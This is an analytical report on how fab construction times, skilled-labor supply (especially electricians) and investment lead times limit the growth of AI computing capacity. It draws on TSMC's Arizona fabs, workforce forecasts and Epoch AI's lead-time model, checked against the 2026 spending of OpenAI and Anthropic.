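VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The world average was 682 days, or about 22 months. Japan averaged 584 days, South Korea 620, Taiwan 654, China 701 and the Americas 736. Southeast Asia was slowest, at 781.

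The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. Over the same period, China went from 14 new fabs to 95, and its average fell from a peak of 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Countries that build more fabs seem to build them faster, but this may be partly because companies choose places where building is quick.

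These averages leave out permits, planning and expansions of existing fabs, which are common at TSMC and Samsung. They also mix small, simple fabs with very large ones. Exyte, which builds fabs, reports in *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* that a fab in Taiwan takes 19 months from permits and design to handover of the building. It says the same work can take twice as long in the United States, and attributes this to complex regulation and less experienced workers. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* adds that pumps, switchgear and similar equipment often arrive late, and that fabs compete with other construction projects for workers, from earthmovers to electricians.

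In the 2010s Taiwan built fabs in 642 days on average, about nine months faster than the United States. That gap is a rough upper limit on the time American builders could save by matching Taiwan's crews, permits and suppliers together. Experienced people working in the best conditions still needed the remaining 21 months.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American fab in 2020, with a budget of $12 billion that has since grown to $265 billion. The project is the best-documented recent case of a company trying to build leading-edge fabs where few workers had done it before.

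| Fab | Construction began | First tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Second | By December 2022 | Late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| Third | April 2025 | September 2027 (plan) | By the end of the decade (target) |
| Fifth | December 2026 | No date | No date |

Crews had begun preparing the site of TSMC's fourth Arizona fab by July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

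TSMC's first Arizona fab fell behind schedule when its tools arrived. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, told investors that Arizona did not have enough workers with the skills to install equipment in a chip fab. He moved the start of production from 2024 to 2025, and TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's construction unions rejected Liu's explanation and accused TSMC of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign labor. The local pipefitters' union asked lawmakers to refuse about 500 visas. TSMC and the unions reached an agreement on training and staffing that December.

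TrendForce describes the fab as a year late, which matches Liu's announcement. But the fab reached volume production in late 2024, within the year TSMC had first promised, so the real delay was probably some months. The two years between the first tools and volume production fit the claim that installation was the problem. TSMC plans to complete the same steps in under a year at the second fab. At the first fab, TSMC also had to train new operators and set up new suppliers, so the difference isn't all due to construction workers.

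The second fab was delayed longer than the first, and labor explains less of the delay. TSMC (2022) planned to start production there in 2026, then moved the date to 2028. In January 2026 it brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026), and on the October call it narrowed the date to the third quarter. The structure had been complete since 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC could bring production forward when demand rose, so it had probably allowed part of the earlier delay because demand was weaker.

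Other American projects were late for reasons that had little to do with workers. TrendForce blames Samsung's delay in Texas on missing subsidies. In 2025, Intel delayed its Ohio fab to 2030 or later as it cut spending to match demand.

The Arizona project is therefore good evidence that a shortage of specialized installers can delay a project by months. It also shows that a rich company can bring such workers from abroad if governments let them in. This works for one site at a time, but TSMC has fewer experienced people to spare with nearly 20 fabs under construction, and it presumably could not staff several times as many in a sudden boom.

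### More compute from the same wafers

Better chips could postpone the need for new fabs. If chip area has to grow by a factor of 1.65 each year, chips that do g times as much work per wafer save ln(g)/ln(1.65) years of expansion. A twofold gain saves about 17 months, and a fivefold gain about three years.

New manufacturing processes give smaller gains than that. TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, will fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area than its current best process, which is worth about four months. A13, which TSMC (2026) announced in April, shrinks every dimension of A14 to 97%, so the area falls to 0.97², or 94%, which is worth about six weeks. These processes also improve speed or power use, but Wei says developing one, building capacity for it and reaching full output takes five to seven years.

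AI could probably do more by designing better chips for manufacturing processes already in use. Nvidia's move from the H100 to Blackwell shows what human designers achieved in about two years on nearly the same process. A Blackwell processor performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second, but it contains two large chips instead of one, so each chip is only about 1.26 times as fast. Blackwell can also calculate with 4-bit numbers where the H100 used at least 8 bits, which doubles its speed again for models that tolerate the lower precision. Designers can halve the number of bits only once or twice more, since two halvings would leave a single bit.

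Nobody knows how much better a superhuman designer's chips would be. Even a perfect design would take most of a year to reach a data center if nothing went wrong, because the fab has to make new masks, process wafers for three or four months, wait for engineers to test the samples and then start volume production. The new design also improves only the chips made after it. If the world's compute would otherwise grow to 2.25 times its starting level in a year, doubling the performance of all chips made that year would raise it to 3.5 times that level.

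Memory could limit the gain further. Much AI work already leaves processors idle while data moves to and from memory, so a chip that does arithmetic twice as fast would often need twice the memory bandwidth to be twice as useful. Memory makers would have to supply that bandwidth, and they too need cleanrooms, tools and time to raise their yields.

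## The supply of electricians and other skilled trades

Data centers, power plants and fabs compete for the same tradespeople, and American builders complain most about a lack of electricians. Construction labor would limit a takeoff only if the buildout were so large that companies could not hire, train or lure away enough workers in time, and complaints alone do not show that.

### Where the workforce forecasts come from

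The best-known figure is that US construction must attract 349,000 net new workers in 2026. It comes from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association. *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (Construction Executive, 2026) explains the method. ABC's economists forecast growth in inflation-adjusted construction spending and convert it to jobs using the historical ratio of about 3,450 jobs per additional $1 billion. They then adjust for job openings, unemployed construction workers and expected retirements.

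ABC's estimate of 349,000 "net new" workers covers every kind of construction, from houses to highways. The term is misleading because most of these workers would replace people who retire. Fortune (2026) compared the estimate with the 181,000 jobs that the whole US economy added in 2025. That number subtracts people who left their jobs and ABC's does not, so the comparison makes the need look larger than it is.

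The forecast also changes a lot. A year earlier, ABC had expected the industry to need 499,000 new workers in 2026, according to Construction Superintendent. It cut the figure by 30% because forecasters had lowered their expectations for construction spending. ABC represents employers, who gain if governments fund training and admit more foreign workers, and its president used the January announcement to ask for a new work visa system. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether ABC's interest affects the result.

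Another widely repeated claim is that electrical work accounts for 45–70% of the cost of building a data center. *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat* (Fore, 2026) attributes the figure to the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main electricians' union. IBEW's *The Data Center Surge* repeats the range without a source. The range seems to come from an older IBEW article, *A 21st Century Goldrush Inside the Race to Store the World’s Data*, from about 2021, in which two executives estimated that 45–70% of construction costs go to the electrical subcontractor. They were Paul Mella, who ran a large electrical contractor, and Ron Rockwood, president of a data center company partly owned by an IBEW pension plan.

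An electrical subcontractor typically buys expensive equipment as well as paying electricians, so the range reflects the money that passes through the subcontractor, not just the cost of labor. Electrical Wholesaling, a trade magazine, puts electrical products and installation together at about 10% of the cost of an average building and more than twice that in a data center. The two estimates may differ because they count different things as construction, but neither separates wages from equipment.

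In October 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office that the company's plans for the next five years would require about 20% of the existing workforce in skilled trades "such as specialized electricians and mechanics". OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), published the same day, instead says the country will need 20% of its skilled workers for new data centers and energy infrastructure. OpenAI commissioned the analysis behind the figure but gave no method in either document, and Lehane's letter also asked for federal money for training. The 20% could mean that a fifth of these workers would be busy for all five years, or that the plans would take as many hours as a fifth of them work in one year, which is a fifth as much labor.

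### Workers per gigawatt

A rough calculation can test these figures. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, estimates that a megawatt of new data center capacity takes about five person-years of skilled labor and a megawatt of new generating capacity takes six. (A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year.) Electricians supply about 1,800 hours, or 0.9 person-years, of the work on each megawatt of data center capacity.

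A one-gigawatt campus therefore needs 5,000 person-years. If it takes two years to build, an average of 2,500 people work there, with more at the peak. A country that completes 10 GW a year at that speed has 20 GW under construction at any time, and 50,000 people on site. If each campus took one year, it would need 5,000 people, but only 10 GW would be under construction, so the total would still be 50,000. Build time affects how many workers one town must house, but it does not change the national total.

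Other evidence suggests that five person-years per megawatt is reasonable, though perhaps high. Chmura, a labor market research firm, cites a study that puts peak employment at 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt and construction time at 18 to 36 months per building. Even if employment stayed at its peak throughout, construction would take one to six person-years per megawatt.

CSIS's figure for electricians may be too low. The IBEW's local branch near Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana had to work out how to find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for at least five years. Dividing that labor by the 2.6 GW of gas plants the local utility planned for the campus gives roughly two to four person-years per megawatt, or two to four times CSIS's figure. However, some of those electricians would build the gas plants, and the branch's manager said nobody knew the real number.

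The table gives the number of skilled workers on the job at any time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 821,000 US electrician jobs in 2025, which is the base for the percentages. (A second count, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), gives 757,220 because it leaves out the self-employed.)

| Workers needed | 10 GW a year | 30 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
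| All trades, data centers only | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| All trades, with an equal amount of new power plants | 110,000 | 330,000 |
| Electricians at data centers, CSIS's hours | 9,000 (1%) | 27,000 (3%) |
| Electricians at data centers, the union's figures for Hyperion | 20,000–40,000 (2–5%) | 60,000–120,000 (7–15%) |

The AI 2027 scenario requires about 23 GW of new AI data centers a year worldwide, so building 30 GW a year in the United States alone would be very fast. Even that pace, with a gigawatt of new power plants for each gigawatt of computing, would occupy only about 5% of the 6.4 million Americans who work in construction and extraction occupations.

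The older IBEW article mentions 100-megawatt data center buildings that cost a billion dollars. For one such building, ABC's ratio implies 3,450 jobs for a year, while CSIS's coefficient implies 500. CSIS counts only the skilled trades, but most of the difference is probably due to the expensive equipment in data centers. Spending on data centers can therefore rise very quickly without the increase in hiring that ABC's ratio suggests.

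OpenAI's 20% also looks high. A fifth of all electricians is about 164,000 people. At the time, OpenAI had committed to 10 GW, which would need between 9,000 and 40,000 person-years of electricians' work. Even if OpenAI meant a fifth of electricians for only one year, its figure is at least four times too large, and the work of building power plants would probably not make up the difference. OpenAI may have had a much bigger buildout in mind, or may have measured its needs against a small group of specialized electricians.

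CSIS forecasts that AI will require between 63,000 and 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030. The low case assumes a boom and bust like the dot-com years, and the high case assumes a transformation on the scale of electrification. CSIS reduced its estimate of the power AI will need in 2030 from 80 GW to about 50 GW because chips are busy only about 60% of the time. That adjustment seems wrong for labor, because crews have to wire and cool a building for its full load however often it reaches that load. The number of workers needed could therefore be up to 60% higher, though still small compared with 6.4 million.

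### How quickly the supply can grow

The number of electricians normally changes slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 75,900 more electrician jobs by 2035, or about 7,600 a year. The electricians in the 30 GW case equal four to 16 years of that growth. The Bureau also projects about 72,700 openings a year, mostly because people retire or change occupation. Fore reports that about 20,000 electricians retire each year, but the Bureau's openings already include retirements, so adding the two numbers would count the same people twice.

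Most electricians learn the trade in a four- or five-year apprenticeship, but they can help builders before they finish. Apprentices spend about 2,000 paid hours a year on the job from the start, and they can do simpler tasks under a qualified electrician's supervision. Experienced workers have to do the supervising and teaching, which limits how many beginners a trade can take on at once.

Fore reports that applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024 and far exceeded the number of places. In a takeoff, office workers who lost their jobs to AI would probably apply too, but that would not create more places.

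CSIS considers instructors perhaps the scarcest input. Someone with data center experience can earn $80,000–120,000 a year as an electrician but only $50,000–70,000 as a teacher. A training center with the right high-voltage and cooling equipment costs $5–10 million. These are small sums for AI companies. *The U.S. construction industry's need for labor is soaring* (Ma, 2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle expected to invest a combined $700 billion in 2026. A hundred training centers at $10 million each would cost $1 billion, about 0.14% of that.

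So far the companies have spent much less. Google pledged $15 million to a training partnership with the Electrical Training Alliance. Meta and the property firm CBRE have planned training centers in Ohio and Indiana, according to Orion's *Data center development fuels soaring demand for skilled construction workers*. OpenAI has promised money to a training nonprofit that works with the building unions, according to an announcement by NABTU, the unions' umbrella organization.

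The unions have expanded anyway, with a record number of members and apprentices in 2025, and some local branches doubled their apprentice classes, according to Fortune (2026). The IBEW branch around Washington, D.C., which covers the world's largest cluster of data centers, has doubled its membership since 2018 to more than 14,700. Its membership grew about 9% a year, roughly as much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of US electricians to grow in ten years. Some of the new members were probably already electricians who moved to the area or had worked without a union, so the country probably gained fewer electricians than the branch gained members.

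Immigration could add workers faster than training, but current US policy restricts it. Anirban Basu, ABC's chief economist, said the flow of undocumented workers into the country fell steeply in 2025. The decline probably hurts homebuilding and general labor more than data center wiring, because most states require electricians to pass a test and hold a license. The accounting firm KPMG found that counties that lost construction workers during an earlier wave of immigration enforcement, from 2008 to 2013, built fewer homes. Prices for new homes of similar quality rose 12–17% within three years, while construction wages did not rise. CSIS recommends admitting skilled workers in the short run, but TSMC's dispute over visas in Arizona suggests that local unions would resist.

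Employers can immediately get more work from existing electricians by having them work longer hours. In Columbus, Ohio, IBEW members on data centers were working 50 to 60 hours a week, sometimes in two shifts. Going from 40 to 55 hours a week adds 38% to a crew's hours, though tired workers probably get less done per hour.

Traveling workers fill local shortages. IBEW's branch near Hyperion had 500 members when the project began, and nearly all who wanted work already had it. Microsoft uses electricians who commute up to 75 miles or move temporarily. The builder DPR Construction offers living allowances, travel stipends and bonuses to workers who relocate, according to HR Dive. None of this increases the national supply of electricians and other skilled workers. Brent Moreland, an IBEW official, said "money is moving that same group of people around the country".

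### What data centers pay

Electricians earned a median of $63,190 in May 2025. *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more* (Paoli, December 2025) cites data from the hiring platform Skillit showing average pay of $81,800 on data center projects and $62,000 on other construction. *Data Center Gold Rush Sparks Big Paydays for Electricians* (PYMNTS) cites an analysis by the job site Indeed that found a 42% pay premium for hourly installation and maintenance jobs at data centers. These averages cover different workers, so experience and longer hours may explain part of the gap.

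Stargate's builders paid inflated wages in Abilene, though pay figures there are scarce. Across most of Texas, an electrician who wires houses earns roughly $20–28 an hour, while data center sites pay about $35–45 before overtime. A homebuilder in west Texas would have to raise pay by more than half to match that.

Wages are such a small part of the cost of an AI data center that its owner can easily outbid homebuilders. At $60 an hour, about what a fully trained union electrician earns near Washington, electricians' wages come to $108 million per gigawatt using CSIS's hours, or about $480 million using the top of the union's range for Hyperion. The computers cost around $20 billion, so doubling electricians' pay would add between 0.5% and 2.4% to that. If the computers lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $330 million a month. Doubling the pay would therefore be worthwhile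 if it opened the campus at least ten days sooner on the lower wage estimate, or six weeks sooner on the higher one.

Pay has risen surprisingly little given these incentives. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports KPMG's figures for the dozen states where developers are building the most data centers. Between early 2024 and early 2026, electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists in those states got weekly raises averaging nearly 7% a year, compared with about 4% across all US industries. Pay should have risen much faster if data centers were bidding for a fixed group of electricians whom no other employer would give up. Other employers seem to have let workers leave without raising pay much to keep them. Alternatively, contractors may pay much of the premium in free housing and travel, which wage statistics may miss.

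### Who loses the workers

Osmonbekov's December 2026 report has the clearest evidence of which contractors are losing workers. Contractors who work on houses cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November, while those who work on data centers, factories and offices added 80,600. Nationwide, pay at electrical contractors outside housing rose 6.7% in the year to early 2026, compared with 2.6% at those that wire homes, the widest gap since at least 2000.

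Homebuilders also report more trouble finding workers. Averaged across nine trades, 47% reported shortages in September, up from 42% in April 2025 and higher than at any time in the housing boom of 2004–2006. Builders started more than 1.8 million homes a year during that boom, but only about 1.36 million in 2025. Shortages are more common now even though builders are starting fewer homes, which suggests that other employers are hiring the workers. The homebuilders' association points to data centers.

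Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, doubts that data centers alone explain the slump in homebuilding and mainly blames high mortgage rates and high house prices relative to incomes. The job figures are consistent with this view, because contractors with fewer houses to build would let workers go whether or not other employers wanted them. Even if all 27,800 workers lost by residential contractors had moved straight to nonresidential contractors, they would account for only about a third of the growth in nonresidential contractors' jobs.

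Data centers' demand for skilled trades is concentrated in a few places. Building unions in central Ohio estimate that data centers account for at least 40% of their members' working hours, and the IBEW branch around Washington estimates at least half. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) describes strained local markets and rising building costs in hubs such as Virginia and Texas. Yet the firm expects data centers to make up only 4.5% of US construction activity in 2030. The shortage may therefore be severe in northern Virginia even if it is mild nationally.

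### Slack in the rest of construction

ABC's survey of its members' backlogs, the months of work they have under contract but have not yet done, shows how uneven the boom is. In July 2026, the 12% of members with data center contracts had 11.4 months of work, while the other 88% had 7.5 (Construction Executive, *Construction Backlog Indicator Plummets in July*, 2026). A month earlier, the figures were 11.0 and 8.5 (Design Cost Data, *Construction Backlog Eases in June, Contractor Confidence Remains Strong*). In October, the average across all members fell again, to 8.1 months, and Basu blamed worsening prospects for the contractors without data center work (Obando, *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October*, 2026).

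Contractors with seven and a half months of work are hardly idle, and a survey of them can't show whether their electricians would move to Louisiana or could handle data center equipment. Spending figures are better evidence about the relevant skills. Spending on factory construction, which uses many of the same industrial electricians and pipefitters, fell 22% in the year to July, according to KPMG (2026). *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026) reports that factory spending fell again in October while data center spending rose sharply. Simonson said other projects were "being held back", which could mean that the boom is pushing them aside or that demand is weak. *Construction's latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (Obando, 2026) attributes contractors' pessimism to both high costs and slow demand outside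 data centers.

### Delays, higher costs or displacement

People who build data centers make the strongest case that labor limits them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has called the shortage of electricians the main problem slowing the company's US data centers. Ben Burgett, a vice president at Gray Construction, which is building a gigawatt across seven campuses, told Bisnow that electricians are "the longest pole of a tent on every project". These firsthand accounts come from companies that can pay well, so they deserve more weight than the national forecasts. But an executive who says electricians finish last may be describing the order of the work, since electricians do much of theirs near the end and would be the last crew on site even if there were plenty of them.

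The consultancy PwC says in *The real risk to the AI economy* that US projects companies have announced but not yet built amount to nearly a decade of work for the current workforce. Many announced projects never get built, so this number is a poor guide to how long the real work would take.

The shortage seems mainly to raise costs and draw workers away from other construction. Data center spending rose 8.6% in September 2026 and had grown at an annualized rate of 217% since May, according to *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* (Obando, 2026). That is an increase of about 47% in four months. Higher prices and expensive equipment may explain part of it, but spending would be unlikely to grow that fast if the shortage were stopping construction. Labor shortages are most likely to cause delays at remote sites, among smaller developers whose crews leave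 for better pay, and in specialties such as chip tool installation, where few people have the experience.

A takeoff would test this conclusion harder than 2026 has. If demand pushed US construction from 10 GW to 30 GW a year within one year, builders would need between 18,000 and 80,000 more electricians, depending on which estimate of hours per megawatt is right. They could probably cover the need for 18,000 through overtime, higher pay and the decline in factory construction. But 80,000 is as many workers as nonresidential contractors added across all trades over the past year, and getting that many electricians would mean taking about a tenth of the country's total away from other work.

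Beyond that scale, the supply of workers becomes a limit. Lehane urged the government in his letter to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year. At CSIS's figure of six person-years per megawatt, that would require 600,000 skilled workers for power plants alone, more than 9% of all workers in construction and extraction occupations. Higher pay could not attract that many without sharply reducing the construction of houses, factories and other buildings, so how fast apprentices qualify would matter much more.

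## How longer lead times slow the growth of computing capacity

A company that wants more compute faces different obstacles depending on how much it wants. It can rent a thousand chips within days, but tens of millions may require a new fab. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI ordered the lead times by the amount of money involved and concluded that compute would soon grow more slowly than it had since 2020.

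### The lead-time table

Epoch AI estimated which step delays a single AI company at each level of spending and how long that step takes.

| What limits the company | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
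| Upgrading an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Google Cloud takes reservations for chips a few days ahead, and Meta needed about six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. These short lead times are easy to check, but estimates of longer ones depend more on judgment. American power plants of 100 to 1,000 MW have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI used the low end of that range because it expected demand from AI to overcome some of the usual obstacles.

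From the first row of the table to the last, spending grows ten-thousandfold and the wait grows by four to five years, or about a year for each tenfold increase in spending. Epoch AI notes that it left out the time needed to train enough workers. An electrician's apprenticeship lasts as long as the longest wait in the table, so labor would matter if the buildout outgrew the existing workforce.

### How a wait becomes slower growth

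A long lead time doesn't slow growth by itself. If a company doubles its order every year and each order takes three years to arrive, deliveries run three years behind but still double every year. Growth slows if lead times lengthen as orders get bigger. It slows much more if the company waits to see what each order earns before placing the next.

If each order multiplies compute by k and takes L years from decision to returns, compute grows by a factor of k^(1/L) a year. If a company triples its compute with each order, its compute grows threefold a year when L is one year, 1.7-fold when L is two, and 1.3-fold when L is four and a half.

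Epoch AI expects investors to fund something like a tenfold increase in computing capacity, then wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next, because the sums are huge and the returns uncertain. The second phase of xAI's Colossus site used nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a system a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. A failed tenfold expansion would cost about 1% as much as a failed thousandfold one.

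Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same problem from the buyer's side in December 2025. Anthropic had to decide how much compute to buy for 2027 when its revenue was running at $8–10 billion a year and he did not know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025). His rule was to buy an amount the company could pay for even if revenue came in near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

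Longer lead times make such a rule more restrictive. If revenue starts at $9 billion and the two growth rates Amodei mentioned each continue for a second year, the range of possible revenue widens from $20–50 billion to about $44–280 billion. A buyer who plans for the bad case will then order a much smaller fraction of the compute it expects to need. In February 2026, Amodei said that revenue growing tenfold a year could soon reach $1 trillion, but that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought compute on that assumption and earned $800 billion (Fortune 2026).

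### Why the forecast says 2035

Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute at about $15 billion in mid-2025, growing 2.2 times a year. The growth rate comes from OpenAI's annual spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would reach $1 trillion, 67 times the mid-2025 level, in ln(67)/ln(2.2), or about 5.3 years, which is late 2030.

A 67-fold increase is about 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year of lead time for each tenfold increase pushes the date back 1.8 years, to 2032. Epoch AI's forecast is about 2035, three years later, because it assumes that the delays accumulate.

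The simplest model of accumulation divides the growth into equal rounds, each starting only when the previous one finishes. Each round is delayed longer than the last because it is larger. With two rounds, the first adds 0.9 years and the second adds 1.8, for a total of 2.7. In general, n rounds add 1.82 × (n + 1)/2 years.

| Rounds, one after another | Growth in each round | Added delay | A trillion dollars in |
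|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67-fold | 1.8 years | 2032 |
| 2 | 8-fold | 2.7 years | 2033 |
| 4 | 2.9-fold | 4.6 years | 2035 |
| 10 | 1.5-fold | 10 years | 2040 |

Epoch AI's date matches four rounds, but its own example of tenfold steps would give about two rounds and a date of 2033. The forecast therefore depends far more on how often investors stop and wait than on how long any one project takes. The last row shows a weakness in assuming that rounds don't overlap, because a company expanding in small steps would normally overlap them, as Crusoe did with its buildings at Abilene. If the rounds overlap fully, the delay returns to 1.8 years and compute still grows 1.8 times a year.

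The estimate that each tenfold increase adds a year to lead times is uncertain. Epoch AI says the effect could plausibly be as small as four months. Over four tenfold increases, that would bring the date for reaching a trillion dollars forward from 2035 to 2032.

### Company spending since the forecast

Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). Starting from $15 billion in mid-2025, the lead-time model gives about $27 billion for mid-2026, and even the trend without delays gives only $33 billion.

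The forecast of an early slowdown was therefore wrong for the two companies that matter most, partly because it assumed the wrong starting growth rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) put OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill at more than $15 billion, around three times the 2024 figure. If spending starts out tripling each year, it reaches a trillion dollars in 2029 without delays and in late 2033 with four rounds of waiting.

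Spending also somewhat overstates the growth in chips. Rental prices per chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Much of Anthropic's recent growth came from capacity that other companies had already built. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5 billion on short-term commitments, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Its compute spending was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, so the short-term commitments were larger than the whole increase, though some of them may have started earlier.

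The biggest of these suppliers is SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029 (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The first deal covered all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. In Epoch AI's table, renting is enough only for companies that need less than $30 million of compute. But Anthropic rents at 500 times that scale with little wait, because xAI had already built the sites for its own use.

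Amodei's caution also cost Anthropic money, because revenue grew much faster than the company had planned for and it had to buy compute at short notice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic blamed an operating loss of $567 million mainly on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. OpenAI had told investors about its large lead in compute, and Kim (2026), in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that underestimating demand would hurt Anthropic. It did, but Anthropic's spending on compute still rose by 77% in one quarter. A cautious company can catch up quickly as long as another company was less cautious about investing in compute.

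The decision to build a data center that opened in 2026 was usually made in 2024 or 2025, so the opening mostly reflects what investors believed then. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that part of the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies are investing in 2026 pays for leases and power contracts that will supply capacity later.

Growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the longest lead times in Epoch AI's table. New fabs become the limit at about $300 billion of spending. OpenAI would pass that level in early 2028 if its spending kept tripling from $50 billion, and the hardest test of the company-level forecast would come only then.

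### The world's stock of chips

Renting doesn't add to the world's total computing capacity, so that total is a better measure of what builders and factories can deliver. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months and later that year that it took weeks, so installation seems to have become faster while the industry grew.

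Several growth rates are in circulation, and they measure different things.

- The total stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*).
- The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023 (Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).
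- Computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year measured (Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

Growth in total computing capacity has probably slowed, but longer lead times are not needed to explain this. If quarterly sales grow 2.5 times a year, the total must eventually grow at that rate too, and the surge of 2023 had temporarily pushed its growth higher. Li also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. That measure accounts for memory and the links between chips, so counting operations alone may exaggerate the slowdown.

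Even at 2.6 times a year, computing capacity would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 135 million at the end of 2027, more than the 100 million that Dean assumed for the AI 2027 scenario. Some suppliers are growing much faster. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

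OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing capacity faster than the world does only while they can take a larger share of the total. They used 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year.

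Slower growth in the stock of computing capacity might also take years to affect AI models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the installed stock would grow 2.3 times a year and the compute for the largest training runs four to five times. Runs could grow faster than the stock because a single run used only about 2.5% of it. At those rates, it would take about five and a half years for one run to need every chip in the world.

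### Contracts for later years

Anthropic now orders some of its computing capacity years in advance. In November, the prospectus for its stock market listing disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of the contracts begin only between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic signed these contracts long before it could know how much the capacity arriving in 2026 would earn, so its rounds of spending overlap.

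The payment schedule gives a rough forecast of Anthropic's compute spending. Anthropic has already committed to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, some 70% of the $101 billion it would need that year if its spending kept growing fourfold annually. Another $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, if the published total through 2030 includes the first year. That averages $117 billion a year, a rate that fourfold growth would pass by the summer of 2027. Continuing the trend beyond 2027 would depend on contracts Anthropic has not yet signed, though it will surely sign more.

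OpenAI's plans suggest a mild slowdown. The company tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025. If its "low double-digit" gigawatt target for 2027 means 12 GW, its power would grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year from 2025 to 2027.

### Lending before the returns arrive

Lenders have also put up money before the returns came in, which Epoch AI did not expect in its essay. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) traced the financing of a $50 billion plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

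The arrangement lets companies borrow against a promise to pay. For the chips, Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's systems for five years. A company set up for this deal borrows $34.5 billion, buys the systems and repays the debt from Anthropic's lease payments. Broadcom guarantees most of this debt in case Anthropic stops paying. For the buildings, five project companies raised $15.2 billion before construction began, and Google partly guarantees the rent.

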